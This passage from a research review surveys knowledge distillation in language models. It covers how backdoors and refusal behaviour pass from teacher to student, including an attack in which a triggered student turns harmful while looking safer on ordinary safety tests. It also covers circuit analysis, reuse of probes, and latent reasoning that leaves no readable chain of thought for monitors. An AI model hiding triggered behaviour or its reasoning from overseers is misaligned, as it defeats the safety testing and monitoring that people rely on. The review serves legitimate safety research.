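Across all four triggers, students trained on text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the original models' 2.2%. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused 20.5%. This is probably because sampled text records only the token the teacher produced, which is almost always the normal one when the prompt has no trigger, while the probabilities can also show a refusal becoming slightly more likely.

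The differences between triggers fit this account. With Dolly probabilities, the common-word trigger averaged 57.5%, while the other three averaged between 21.5% and 23.1%. Ordinary questions often contain "name" or "many", so training presumably exposed the student to how the teacher's probabilities responded to parts of the trigger.

None of the students ever reproduced the planted refusal word for word. A search for that sentence would have reported no transfer at all.

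Mansurov and colleagues contrast this with knowledge of benchmark questions, which they say passes through every channel. Training on number sequences alone raised the students' average on GPQA, a hard science test, from 26.3% to 29.4%. This is weak evidence because GPQA's Diamond set has only 198 questions and an ordinary teacher's numbers also raised one student's score by 2 points. More convincing evidence comes from ARC-Challenge, another science test, where the same student gained 6.3 points from a benchmark-trained teacher's numbers and lost 2.6 points with an ordinary teacher's. Most of the results, including those on backdoors, come from a single training run.

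Dang and colleagues also failed to pass on a conditional habit through text. Their teacher model destroyed things mainly after a trigger phrase. Its students didn't pick up any of this behaviour, but the teacher itself had only partly learned the rule.

Developers can't assume that testing will reveal a backdoor. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on a method in which the student learns from the teacher's assessment of the student's own text. Trained with a backdoored teacher on prompts that contained the trigger, the student learned to behave harmfully when triggered. Without the trigger, it refused harmful requests more often, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

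How much the outputs reveal also varies by architecture. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals and let students match only their scores for handwritten digits. In the notation of the theorem, the part of the teacher's weight change that a student can recover is roughly

Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹JΔ

where λ is a constant that stabilises the calculation. Zhang and Chen then computed how much of the trouser–sandal confusion this recoverable part accounts for. In convolutional networks the fraction was about zero, and so was the transfer. In a narrow, fully connected network it was 0.11, and the student showed 41% of the teacher's confusion. In a quantum neural network the figures were 0.73 and 95%. The fraction therefore ranks these networks correctly, but it doesn't predict the amount of transfer.

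### Losing wanted behaviour

Distillation can also remove safety behaviour that the student already had. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with small models that refused most harmful requests and distilled larger models into them on harmless Dolly instructions. The loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities. They formatted the data either as plain text or with a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. The main tests all used the chat template.

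The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, on the benchmark where each model's refusals weakened most under chat-format distillation.

| Student | Benchmark | Before | No teacher, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
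| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

Refusals in Gemma and Qwen weakened just as much after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher, so the cause was further training in the chat format, not anything the models copied. Only LLaMA's refusals weakened clearly more with a teacher.

In a follow-up by Budathoki and colleagues, the large loss appeared only when both the student and the teacher used the chat template. Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure was 18.3% when only the student used it and 16.9% when only the teacher did. This suggests that the student's format is not the main cause, although they conclude that it is.

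A student can also learn a task without learning to avoid harmful output as well as its teacher does. In *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a Llama-3-8B student learned to judge whether a question calls for treating demographic groups differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The teacher, DeepSeek-Chat, supplied the correct explanations. The student's accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, but 26.8% of its explanations were more harmful than those it had given before training, often because they no longer pointed out a prejudiced assumption. The same kinds of harm appeared in only 2.0% of the teacher's explanations. DeepSeek-Chat was also the main judge of harm, which may have made the teacher's figure too low, though the gap is very large.

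Pan and colleagues then trained the student on safer explanations for the problem cases, which reduced the number of such cases from 435 to 119. They had found those cases among the test prompts, so the improvement on new prompts may well be smaller.

### The internal channel

Security researchers have used internal matching to remove backdoors from image classifiers. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored classifier on a small set of clean images, about 5% of the training data. The defender then trains the original on the same images to match the copy's attention maps, which are heat maps of the kind Zagoruyko and Komodakis used. The method worked against six kinds of attack with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

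Later tests, such as those in BackdoorBench (2022), found that the method worked much better against some triggers than others. Its weakness is that the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the compromised model. If fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor, the student is trained to match a teacher that still has it.

A limited search found no study that matched hidden states in language models and then measured refusals, backdoors or traits, though some may exist. In the closest result, from Mason-Williams and colleagues, a small language model became more likely to repeat its teacher's errors when it was trained to match a late layer. Anything more specific has to be inferred from studies of output distillation.

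Whether we should expect a trait to transfer depends on the loss. If a preference amounts to adding nearly the same vector to every activation, it is a shift in the sense used earlier, and squared error without a projector would train the student to copy it directly. Linear CKA doesn't penalize a difference in shift, and a projector with an added constant can compensate for one, so a student could match the teacher well under either without acquiring the preference at that layer. The student might still acquire it from later layers or from the teacher's outputs.

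Matching activations on ordinary prompts could miss a backdoor, because a feature that detects a rare trigger barely varies on those prompts and the usual losses put little weight on directions with low variance. Activations might still reveal more about a backdoor than probabilities do, just as probabilities reveal more than text.

Matching could also help a student keep its refusals if the target is the student's own earlier state, much as FARE keeps an image encoder's features close to the originals. Budathoki and colleagues provide some support for this by measuring each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After distillation in the chat format, the direction's cosine similarity to the original fell to between 0.53 and 0.75. After distillation in plain text, which generally did less damage, it stayed at 0.97 or higher.

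But the LLaMA results are a reason not to rely on that measure. The plain-text student kept a similarity of 0.97 and separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, yet the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 29.8%. A student can evidently preserve the internal distinction and still act on it less often. Anyone who tries hidden-state matching as a safeguard would therefore need to test refusals directly. For backdoors, a good start would be to add hidden states as another channel in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, since the teachers, triggers and prompts already exist.

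## Whether the student works the way the teacher does

A student can give the same answers as its teacher but arrive at them differently, so a correct explanation of the teacher's internals may not apply to the student.

### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a set of components, usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, that carry out a task together. Activation patching is the standard test of whether a component belongs to a circuit. For example, a model should complete "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave the ball to" with "Anna". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt with other names. A third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one head's activation with the saved one. If "Anna" is now more likely than in the second run, the model's answer depends on that head's activation, which a probe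 alone can't show.

In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activation with an average, which removes its information about the particular prompt, and measures how much worse the model does. Path patching applies the same idea to the connection between two components.

### What ordinary distillation does to a circuit

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a 6-layer student trained on GPT-2's outputs. In the main task, the models had to continue a series of numerals scattered among other words. The measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct numeral minus its raw score for the last numeral in the prompt.

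A component counted as part of the circuit if ablating it cut the logit difference by at least 20%. Ablating everything outside the circuit reduced each model's logit difference by about a fifth. Ablating the circuit itself lowered it from 6.12 to −0.28 in GPT-2 and from 3.75 to −0.31 in DistilGPT-2, so the circuits produce most of the logit difference.

The table shows how much the logit difference changed when they ablated the main attention heads.

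| What the head does | GPT-2 (%) | DistilGPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds repeated items | −28 | no such head |
| Detects the numerals | −33 | −88 |
| Moves them to the last position | −42 | −73 |
| Computes the next numeral | −35 | −78 |

The student has three of the four heads but depends on each much more. Two neighbouring feed-forward blocks in the teacher seem to have merged into one in the student, which resembles both (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69). Another teacher block, which pushed GPT-2 toward repeating the last numeral, has no clear counterpart in the student. Its absence probably does no harm, because GPT-2 did slightly better without it.

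Ablating a single component lowered the logit difference by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in its student DistilGPT-2. The average was 6.3% for BERT and 16.9% for its student DistilBERT, and 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2% for its student Minitron-4B. Haskins and Adams conclude that students have fewer backups. But each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so a typical component would contribute about twice as much anyway. That could explain much of the difference in the BERT and Llama pairs, but less in the GPT-2 pair. Haskins and Adams also expect students to cope worse with unusual inputs, which ablation doesn't test.

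The BERT pair shows that two models can have similar activations but depend on them to very different degrees. The last feed-forward blocks of the teacher and student had activations with a cosine similarity of 0.93, but ablating the block reduced the teacher's logit difference by 77% and the student's by only 5%.

Haskins and Adams therefore propose an alignment score that combines how similar paired components are with how similar their importance is. The score is hard to interpret. GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT-2 scored 0.94 on a version of the task with number words, although DistilGPT-2 ranked the wrong answer above the right one. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, still scored 0.77 on numerals. Most components probably matter little in either model, and the score counts that as agreement.

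### One circuit that survived and one that didn't

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) looked for two well-studied GPT-2 circuits in DistilGPT-2. One handles indirect objects, as in the example with Anna and Tom. The other handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a two-digit number greater than 32.

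| Task | GPT-2 accuracy (%) | DistilGPT-2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 94.8 | 35.2 |
| Greater than | 94.0 | 87.3 |

Guessing between the two names would score 50%, so the student is systematically wrong about indirect objects. This may be because it favours the name that appears more often, but they didn't test that. Haskins and Adams also found that DistilGPT-2 fails this task.

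GPT-2 relies on "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Some of the student's heads had attention patterns that correlated with a name mover's (up to 0.78), but none of them singled out the right name. The average CKA of 0.92 between layers at the same relative depth is weak evidence of a faithful copy, because it was measured on ordinary children's stories rather than the indirect-object prompts, and CKA can stay high when a low-variance feature disappears.

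The student matched the teacher much more closely on the greater-than circuit. Patching a head in the first layer raised the probability of a valid year by 0.33 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in DistilGPT-2. GPT-2's head 1 in layer 9, which it uses to compare years, closely matches a head in DistilGPT-2's layer 4. Their attention patterns have an average correlation of 0.945.

DistilGPT-2 probably inherited this head directly from GPT-2, because its developers initialised it with every other layer of GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say instead that distillation moved the head to a shallower layer. But the head is head 1 of its layer in both models, and in the numeral task, heads 4, 11 and 1 in the teacher match heads 4, 11 and 1 in the student. It is very unlikely that training rebuilt all of these heads in the same positions, so it probably left the copied ones in place.

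This also complicates the suggestion that circuits survive when they fit within the student's depth. Both circuits use heads at layer numbers that a six-layer model doesn't have. The idea is still plausible because the indirect-object circuit involves a longer chain of steps, but which layers the developers copied may matter just as much. Two circuits in one pair of models are not enough to separate these explanations.

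A student the same size as its teacher doesn't necessarily learn the same neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which a feed-forward layer learned to imitate another of identical architecture and width. Many of the teacher's neurons had a student neuron with exactly the same output direction, but the input directions matched less well, and the student didn't learn all of the teacher's neurons.

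### Training a student to copy a circuit

If ordinary distillation does not control which mechanism the student learns, one remedy is to train the student to match the teacher's mechanism. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tried this in *Circuit Distillation* on entity tracking, in which a model reads where several objects are and then completes a sentence such as "Box D contains the". The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had fine-tuned on arithmetic, which earlier work had found to improve entity tracking. The main student had 1 billion parameters.

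The method has three steps.

1. Find the heads that matter for the task in each model, using path patching.
2. Pair each student head with a teacher head by ablating them one at a time and comparing the effects.
3. Train the student on the teacher's answers while also raising the CKA between paired heads.

For the second step, let S be the student's normal performance, Sₕ its performance without head h, and T₉ the teacher's performance without its ninth head, say. The mismatch between those two heads is

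d = |(S − Sₕ) − (S − T₉)| = |T₉ − Sₕ|

and each student head gets the teacher head with the smallest mismatch. The student's normal performance cancels, so the rule simply pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models performing equally well. That is a crude criterion. The student starts at 68% accuracy and the teacher at 85%, so a student head that does nothing would be best matched by a teacher head whose removal costs 17 points. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the pairing is heuristic.

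The training loss is

L = L_task + 0.5 · Σ (1 − CKA)

with the sum taken over the pairs. CKA compares the heads' outputs at the last token across a batch of prompts. Only the weights belonging to the student's circuit heads change, and the rest stay frozen.

The table gives accuracy for the 1-billion-parameter student. "Circuit alone" means that all other attention heads are ablated.

| Training | Whole model (%) | Circuit alone (%) |
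|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 65 |
| All weights, teacher's probabilities | 76 | 66 |
| Circuit heads, teacher's answers | 73 | 69 |
| Same, plus CKA with random pairs | 58 | 54 |
| Same, plus CKA between whole layers | 74 | 71 |
| Same, plus CKA between paired heads | 77 | 73 |

Matching the paired heads raised accuracy by 4 points over training the same heads on answers alone. Pairing heads at random lowered accuracy a lot, so the benefit doesn't come from adding just any CKA loss. Matching whole layers is the fairer comparison, because it gives the student a sensible target without pairing heads. Matching paired heads beat it by 3 points. It beat ordinary distillation of the whole model by only 1 point here, but by 4 points for a 3-billion-parameter student (82% against 78%). The method also improved accuracy on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs.

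Better accuracy doesn't establish that the student uses the teacher's mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues compared the smaller student's heads with the teacher's before and after training. CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. This rise is expected because the loss directly rewards it. CKA with unpaired teacher heads stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, so the increase was specific to the paired heads.

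Two measurements that the loss doesn't target are more telling. In the teacher, some heads retrieve the answer by attending from the last token to the object in the right box. In the three student heads paired with the strongest of these, attention to the right object rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after training on answers alone, and to 0.56 with CKA added. The researchers also repeated the first stage of path patching, which measures each head's direct effect on the output. Before training, the rank correlation between the scores of student heads and their teacher partners was 0.18. Training on answers alone raised it to 0.27, and adding CKA raised it to 0.55.

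This is decent evidence that the paired heads took on some of the same causal roles. The size of the effect is uncertain, since with 34 pairs a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.75. After training with CKA, 18 of the student's 20 most important heads belonged to the trained circuit, compared with 16 after training on answers alone. That result is less persuasive than it sounds, because all 20 belonged to the circuit before training. The researchers also didn't repeat the later stages of path patching, which trace how earlier heads find the right box, so a student could share the teacher's last step and still locate the box differently.

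The method needs access to the teacher's activations, a circuit that someone has already mapped, and a student with at least a weak version of the skill. Researchers have mapped circuits for few of the abilities that matter for safety.

### A sparse model as a readable stand-in

Researchers can also use matching to understand a model they already have. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The sparse model's circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model with the same overall performance.

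One circuit, with 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early feed-forward block produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the presence signal to find the opening mark and copies the type signal to the end of the string.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model that is sparse. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that connect it to an existing dense model. Before every attention and feed-forward block, a bridge uses one map to convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another to do the reverse. Here the dense model is the teacher and the sparse model is the student.

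The training loss includes squared error in both directions. Training also joins the two models into a hybrid, with a bridge as the stitching layer, and pushes the hybrid's output toward the dense model's. Unlike in ordinary model stitching, one of the two networks can change to make the hybrid work.

To test the bridges, the researchers gave a 4-layer dense model a double-quoted string. They worked out how the sparse model's signal for quote type would change if the string were single-quoted, translated that change through a bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit had a weaker effect, making the model treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while".

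If the bridges translated perfectly before and after every block, each sparse block would do the same job as its dense counterpart on the kind of text used in training. The sparse model would then be a correct description of what each dense block computes, but not of how it does so, because very different weights can implement the same function. Real bridges are imperfect, and these were trained on hybrids that cross between the models only once, so small errors could build up over several crossings.

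The two edits support the claim that the bridge found a direction in the dense model that influences the choice of quotation mark. They don't establish that the dense model normally sets that direction through the steps visible in the sparse circuit. The researchers chose the signals by hand, tried two tasks, and call the results preliminary.

Correctly predicting a failure is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. A sparse model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability, tested without a bridge.

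*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. A bridge between a sparse model and a dense one translates activations but not weights, so it can't transfer explanations of individual weights to the dense model.

### Reusing probes, steering vectors and features

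A developer who has built probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders for the teacher may want to use them on the student. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change what the model does. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A limited search found no test of any of these tools on a language model that had learned to match its teacher's hidden states, so the evidence comes from related cases.

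Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied GPT-2's sparse autoencoders unchanged to DistilGPT-2. In the middle and last layers, matched by relative depth, each feature's activity in the two models correlated at about 0.53, and features were about half as active in the student. The correlation fell to 0.09 when they applied the autoencoder from GPT-2's layer 5 to the student's layer 5. The autoencoders are therefore partly usable on the student, but nearly useless if applied at the wrong depth, even though the student was initialized with the teacher's layers.

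There is no reason to expect a student trained from scratch to share the teacher's axes, so its developer would need a map between the two. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between separately trained models of different sizes from the same family. A distillation projector, which maps student to teacher, is enough to convert a teacher's probe, but a steering vector needs a map from teacher to student. A sparse autoencoder needs both maps, one to read the features and one to write the activation back. A developer who plans to reuse these tools should therefore keep the projector after training and fit a second map from teacher to student.

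Results varied by tool:

- **Probes** did well. Averaged over eight datasets, probes trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model read a 160-million-parameter one through the map about as accurately as probes trained on the larger model.
- **Steering vectors** for the language of the reply, moved between Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Vectors for following formatting instructions did worse.
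- **Sparse autoencoders** needed more training after the transfer, though starting from the transferred version saved 30% to 50% of the computation at high levels of accuracy.

Features tied to sentence structure transferred more consistently than features tied to meaning, which tended to transfer either well or badly. This is a concern for safety work, which mostly involves features tied to meaning.

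Training new probes on a student is a much easier test than reusing the teacher's probes. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distilled a Pythia model with 410 million parameters into narrower students, the smallest with 128 dimensions, and trained new probes for six concepts, such as whether a text is French or contains code. Accuracy changed by only 1.27 points on average. But these concepts are easy to detect, and the result doesn't show that the teacher's own probes would have worked on the students.

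*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is the most thorough test of direct probe reuse. It uses four open models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared with R1, its much larger reasoning model. Tsatsos trained a probe on each original model to detect harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the distilled version. None of these probes was trained on R1, the teacher.

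| Model | AUROC before distillation | Same probe, after | New probe, after | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The last column shows how far distillation turned the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. This angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked, because even a turn of more than 30 degrees can leave most of the separation intact. In a simple model, a probe keeps a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 87% for 30 degrees. The real probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions they ignore.

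Results were similar for the chat versions of the same models. Tsatsos also cites Kissane and colleagues, who found that a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on that version. They found that the same approach failed on an early Gemma model.

All of these students started from the model the tool was built for, so they are more like FARE's image encoder than a new network that learns through a projector. The probes are also imperfect on the original models. On a second set of prompts, their AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that saw just the text.

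AUROC also doesn't capture everything that changed, because it depends only on how a probe ranks prompts. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests when applied to the original models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. A probe can therefore maintain its AUROC after distillation and still need a new threshold to be usable as a filter.

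## Matching hidden states to replace written reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought, helps on problems with several steps because the model can use each written step as input for the next. It is also much easier to read than activations, and human or automated overseers check it for signs of misbehaviour. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) point out in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* that this often works reasonably well, even though the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

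Written reasoning is also slow, since a model may produce thousands of tokens before it answers. To save time, developers can train a student to reach, without writing out any reasoning, the hidden states that a teacher has after reasoning in text. The student then leaves no chain of thought to read. All the experiments below use small language models, mostly on school arithmetic.

### Implicit chain of thought

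Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, started with a GPT-2 teacher that writes out its reasoning steps. The teacher's hidden states form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each reasoning token. The researchers kept one state per layer along the diagonal, from the bottom layer at the first token to the top layer near the last, and then trained in three stages.

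1. A student learns to answer from the question and the teacher's selected states.
2. A second network, the emulator, learns to predict those states from the question alone, by minimizing squared error. It predicts one state per layer, so work that the teacher spread over many tokens has to fit into one pass through the layers.
3. The emulator takes the teacher's place, and the two networks train together on the final answer.

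Squared error works poorly when there are several good ways to reason. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. The single prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the two hidden states, which matches neither order. For word problems, the emulator therefore predicts a separate state for each possible token, along with how likely that token is.

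On five-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Medium scored 2% when it answered directly, 96% with implicit reasoning and 100% with written reasoning. Implicit reasoning was about five times as fast as written reasoning. On GSM8K's word problems, the scores were 17%, 22% and 44%, in the same order, so implicit reasoning lost most of the benefit of writing.

The third stage, which rewarded only the answer, also made the reasoning unreadable. Because each predicted state came with a token, Deng and colleagues could list the tokens and compare them with the teacher's steps. Before the third stage, the tokens looked similar to those steps. The third stage raised the system's score on validation problems from 9.4% to 21.9%, but afterwards the tokens no longer made sense.

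### CODI: one model, one matched token

In Shen, Yan and colleagues' *CODI* (2025), one model plays both parts. As the teacher, it learns to write the steps and then the answer. As the student, it reads the same question and produces six latent states before answering. To make a latent state, the model takes the last layer's vector at the current position, passes it through a small network, and uses it as the next input instead of turning it into a word. The loss has three parts:

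L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_KD

L_teacher is the ordinary next-token loss on the written steps and the answer. L_student is the same loss on the answer alone. The third part is the internal matching:

L_KD = (1/M) Σₗ |hₗ(teacher) − hₗ(student)|

The sum runs over the model's M layers, but only at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". Shen and colleagues chose it because the colon's activation in the written version already contains information from the steps. They use no projector, scale the difference by how much the teacher's activations vary, and let this loss change only the student's side.

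The training data also omits the last written step. Otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and the hidden state at the colon would encode little of the reasoning. With GPT-2, putting the last step back lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing L_KD instead lowered it to 24.5%.

In one of their test problems, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and 6 times as many on Tuesday, and the student must work out how far he walked on Wednesday if his three-day total is 41. In training, the teacher's side of such a problem would include "4×6=24" and "4+24=28" before "The answer is:", while the student has only the question and its own vectors. To read these vectors, Shen and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to a vector and lists the tokens that score highest.

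| Student's position | Top token | Matching written step |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 24 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Latent state 1 | ! | |
| Latent state 2 | 28 | 4 + 24 = 28 |
| Latent state 3 | !" | |
| Latent state 4 | 28 | |
| Latent state 5 | >> | |
| Latent state 6 | 28 | |
| After "The answer is:" | 13 | 41 − 28 = 13 |

At the colon, the model attends to the 41 in the question and to latent state 4, among other tokens. L_KD compares student and teacher only at the colon, and no part of the loss requires 24 or 28 at any earlier position.

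### SIM-CoT: a target for every step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, give each latent state a target of its own. During training, a second language model, the decoder, receives latent state zₖ and has to write out step k of the reasoning:

L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,<ₜ)

Here yₖ,ₜ is token t of step k. The error signal passes through the decoder into the latent states, which pushes each state to encode its step. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) therefore classifies CODI as weak supervision and SIM-CoT as strong. The decoder isn't needed after training, but an overseer can keep it to turn the states back into text.

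Wei and colleagues were motivated more by accuracy than by oversight. They had studied Coconut, an earlier method that replaces written steps with latent states a few at a time. With five latent states, Coconut's accuracy fell to as low as 12.5%. The states had become nearly identical, and they decoded mostly to numbers and almost never to operators such as + and −. Adding the decoder to Coconut on GPT-2 raised its normal accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% for written reasoning.

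### How close it comes to written reasoning

Wei and colleagues also added the decoder to CODI. These are their accuracies on GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | Direct answer | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 1B | 28.8 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3B | 38.3 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 8B | 39.5 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

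CODI's six hidden states and two markers take up 8 positions. In Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 tests, the written reasoning averaged 25 tokens as bare equations and 62 as full sentences. CODI therefore shortened the equations 3.1-fold and the full sentences 7.8-fold, and it reduced the time per problem by factors of 2.7 and 5.9, respectively.

Written reasoning is still well ahead in newer results. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.1% for Qwen3-4B with about 120 tokens of written reasoning. The paper's own method reached 62.2% with 6.5 tokens, the best of the latent methods compared. It compresses pictures of the written reasoning into tokens from a learned vocabulary, then trains the model to produce those tokens rather than to match hidden states. On MATH-500, which is harder, an 8B model scored 54.0% with this method and 69.4% with written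 reasoning, which took about ten times as many tokens.

Chang and colleagues list CODI at 7.3%, well below the 27.4% for answering directly. They took the 7.3% from earlier work, and it is hard to reconcile with CODI's 61.1% on Llama 8B. A failed training run seems a more likely cause of the low score than a limit of the method, but the score still suggests that CODI is hard to get working on a new model.

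Comparing CODI with the direct-answer baseline exaggerates the contribution of the latent states, because CODI also trains on written reasoning and the baseline does not. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, trained a single Llama 1B model to answer directly, with latent states or with written reasoning. It scored 36.7% on GSM8K directly, 41.6% with latent states and 42.1% with written reasoning. In a similar test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that CODI's latent states raised the score by 5.9 points with GPT-2 and lowered it by 2.4 points with Llama 1B. Much of CODI's advantage apparently comes from having learned to write the steps. On two logic tasks, the models nearly always gave the same answer with or without latent states.

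### Do the latent states mean what the text meant?

Matching a single token gives very little reason to think so. Shen and colleagues' own justification shows why. If one simplifies attention by leaving out the softmax, written reasoning changes the colon's attention output by

Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ

where q is the colon's query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of reasoning token i. The student has to reproduce the effect of this sum, but a sum does not determine its terms. Six latent states could divide it up in any way, in any order, or one state could supply all of it.

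The states often hold the expected numbers. When CODI answered correctly, Shen and colleagues found the right intermediate results among the top five tokens for 97.1% of one-step problems and 75.0% of three-step ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched CODI and Coconut for the whole expected chain of steps and found it for up to 65–93% of correct answers, but less often for wrong ones. They cite *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) as finding intermediate states in CODI on tasks with fewer than three steps.

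The best evidence that the model uses these numbers comes from activation patching. On three-step problems, Cywinski and colleagues found the two intermediate values in the third and fifth latent vectors. Accuracy didn't change when they replaced these vectors with averages from other problems that had the same values, but it fell when the averages came from problems with different values. When they replaced only the fifth vector, the model sometimes gave the answer that the new value implied, far more often than when they used a random vector.

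But matching doesn't seem to make the states readable. When Shen and colleagues used a separate, fixed teacher and a student that never learned to write the steps, accuracy fell to 27.1% and the latent states decoded to nothing meaningful, even with the matching loss still in place. Teaching the student to write the steps as well brought accuracy back to 42.2%. The most likely explanation is that a model that practises writing steps with the same weights reuses those steps in its latent states. Cywinski and colleagues suspect the same, and warn that models trained by reinforcement learning without a written teacher may be much harder to read.

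A latent state that can be decoded still gives a reader less information than written reasoning. The text "4+24=28" shows which numbers the model added, while the latent state decodes only to 28. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out the kind of numbers that CODI's states decode to, and it scored 34.0%, compared with CODI's 43.7%. Adding the operators raised the score to 35.7%. Something in CODI's training or latent states therefore helps the model but doesn't appear in the decoded tokens. Cywinski and colleagues found that the correct intermediate values were highly probable even when the final answer was wrong, so checking those values would not reveal the error.

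SIM-CoT gives a better reason to trust the decoded text, because each state has to contain enough information to reconstruct its reasoning step. But the model doesn't have to use that information when it answers, and probes have the same weakness.

### Testing whether a monitor can cope

Ferreira and colleagues tested monitoring directly, using four versions of Llama 1B: one that answers directly, one that reasons in writing, CODI, and SIM-CoT built on CODI. Each model answered every question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint in which the user suggested the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the correct answer only with the hint. The monitor had access only to the hinted run and had to detect whether the model had relied on the hint. The original models differed widely in how much they used hints, so the researchers trained them further to exploit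 hints and tested them at many points during this training.

They compared several readers, including a fine-tuned language model and a probe on the activations at the answer. The language model read the question and the visible output, sometimes with the latent states turned into text. The table gives AUROC for mathematics (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (ECQA). The last column gives the probe's AUROC on an unfamiliar set of questions (SIQA). The GSM8K and ECQA figures are the reported scores on unfamiliar data plus the reported drops, so rounding may shift them by 0.01.

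| Model | GSM8K, visible text | GSM8K, logit lens | GSM8K, probe | ECQA, visible text | ECQA, probe | SIQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.87 | | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
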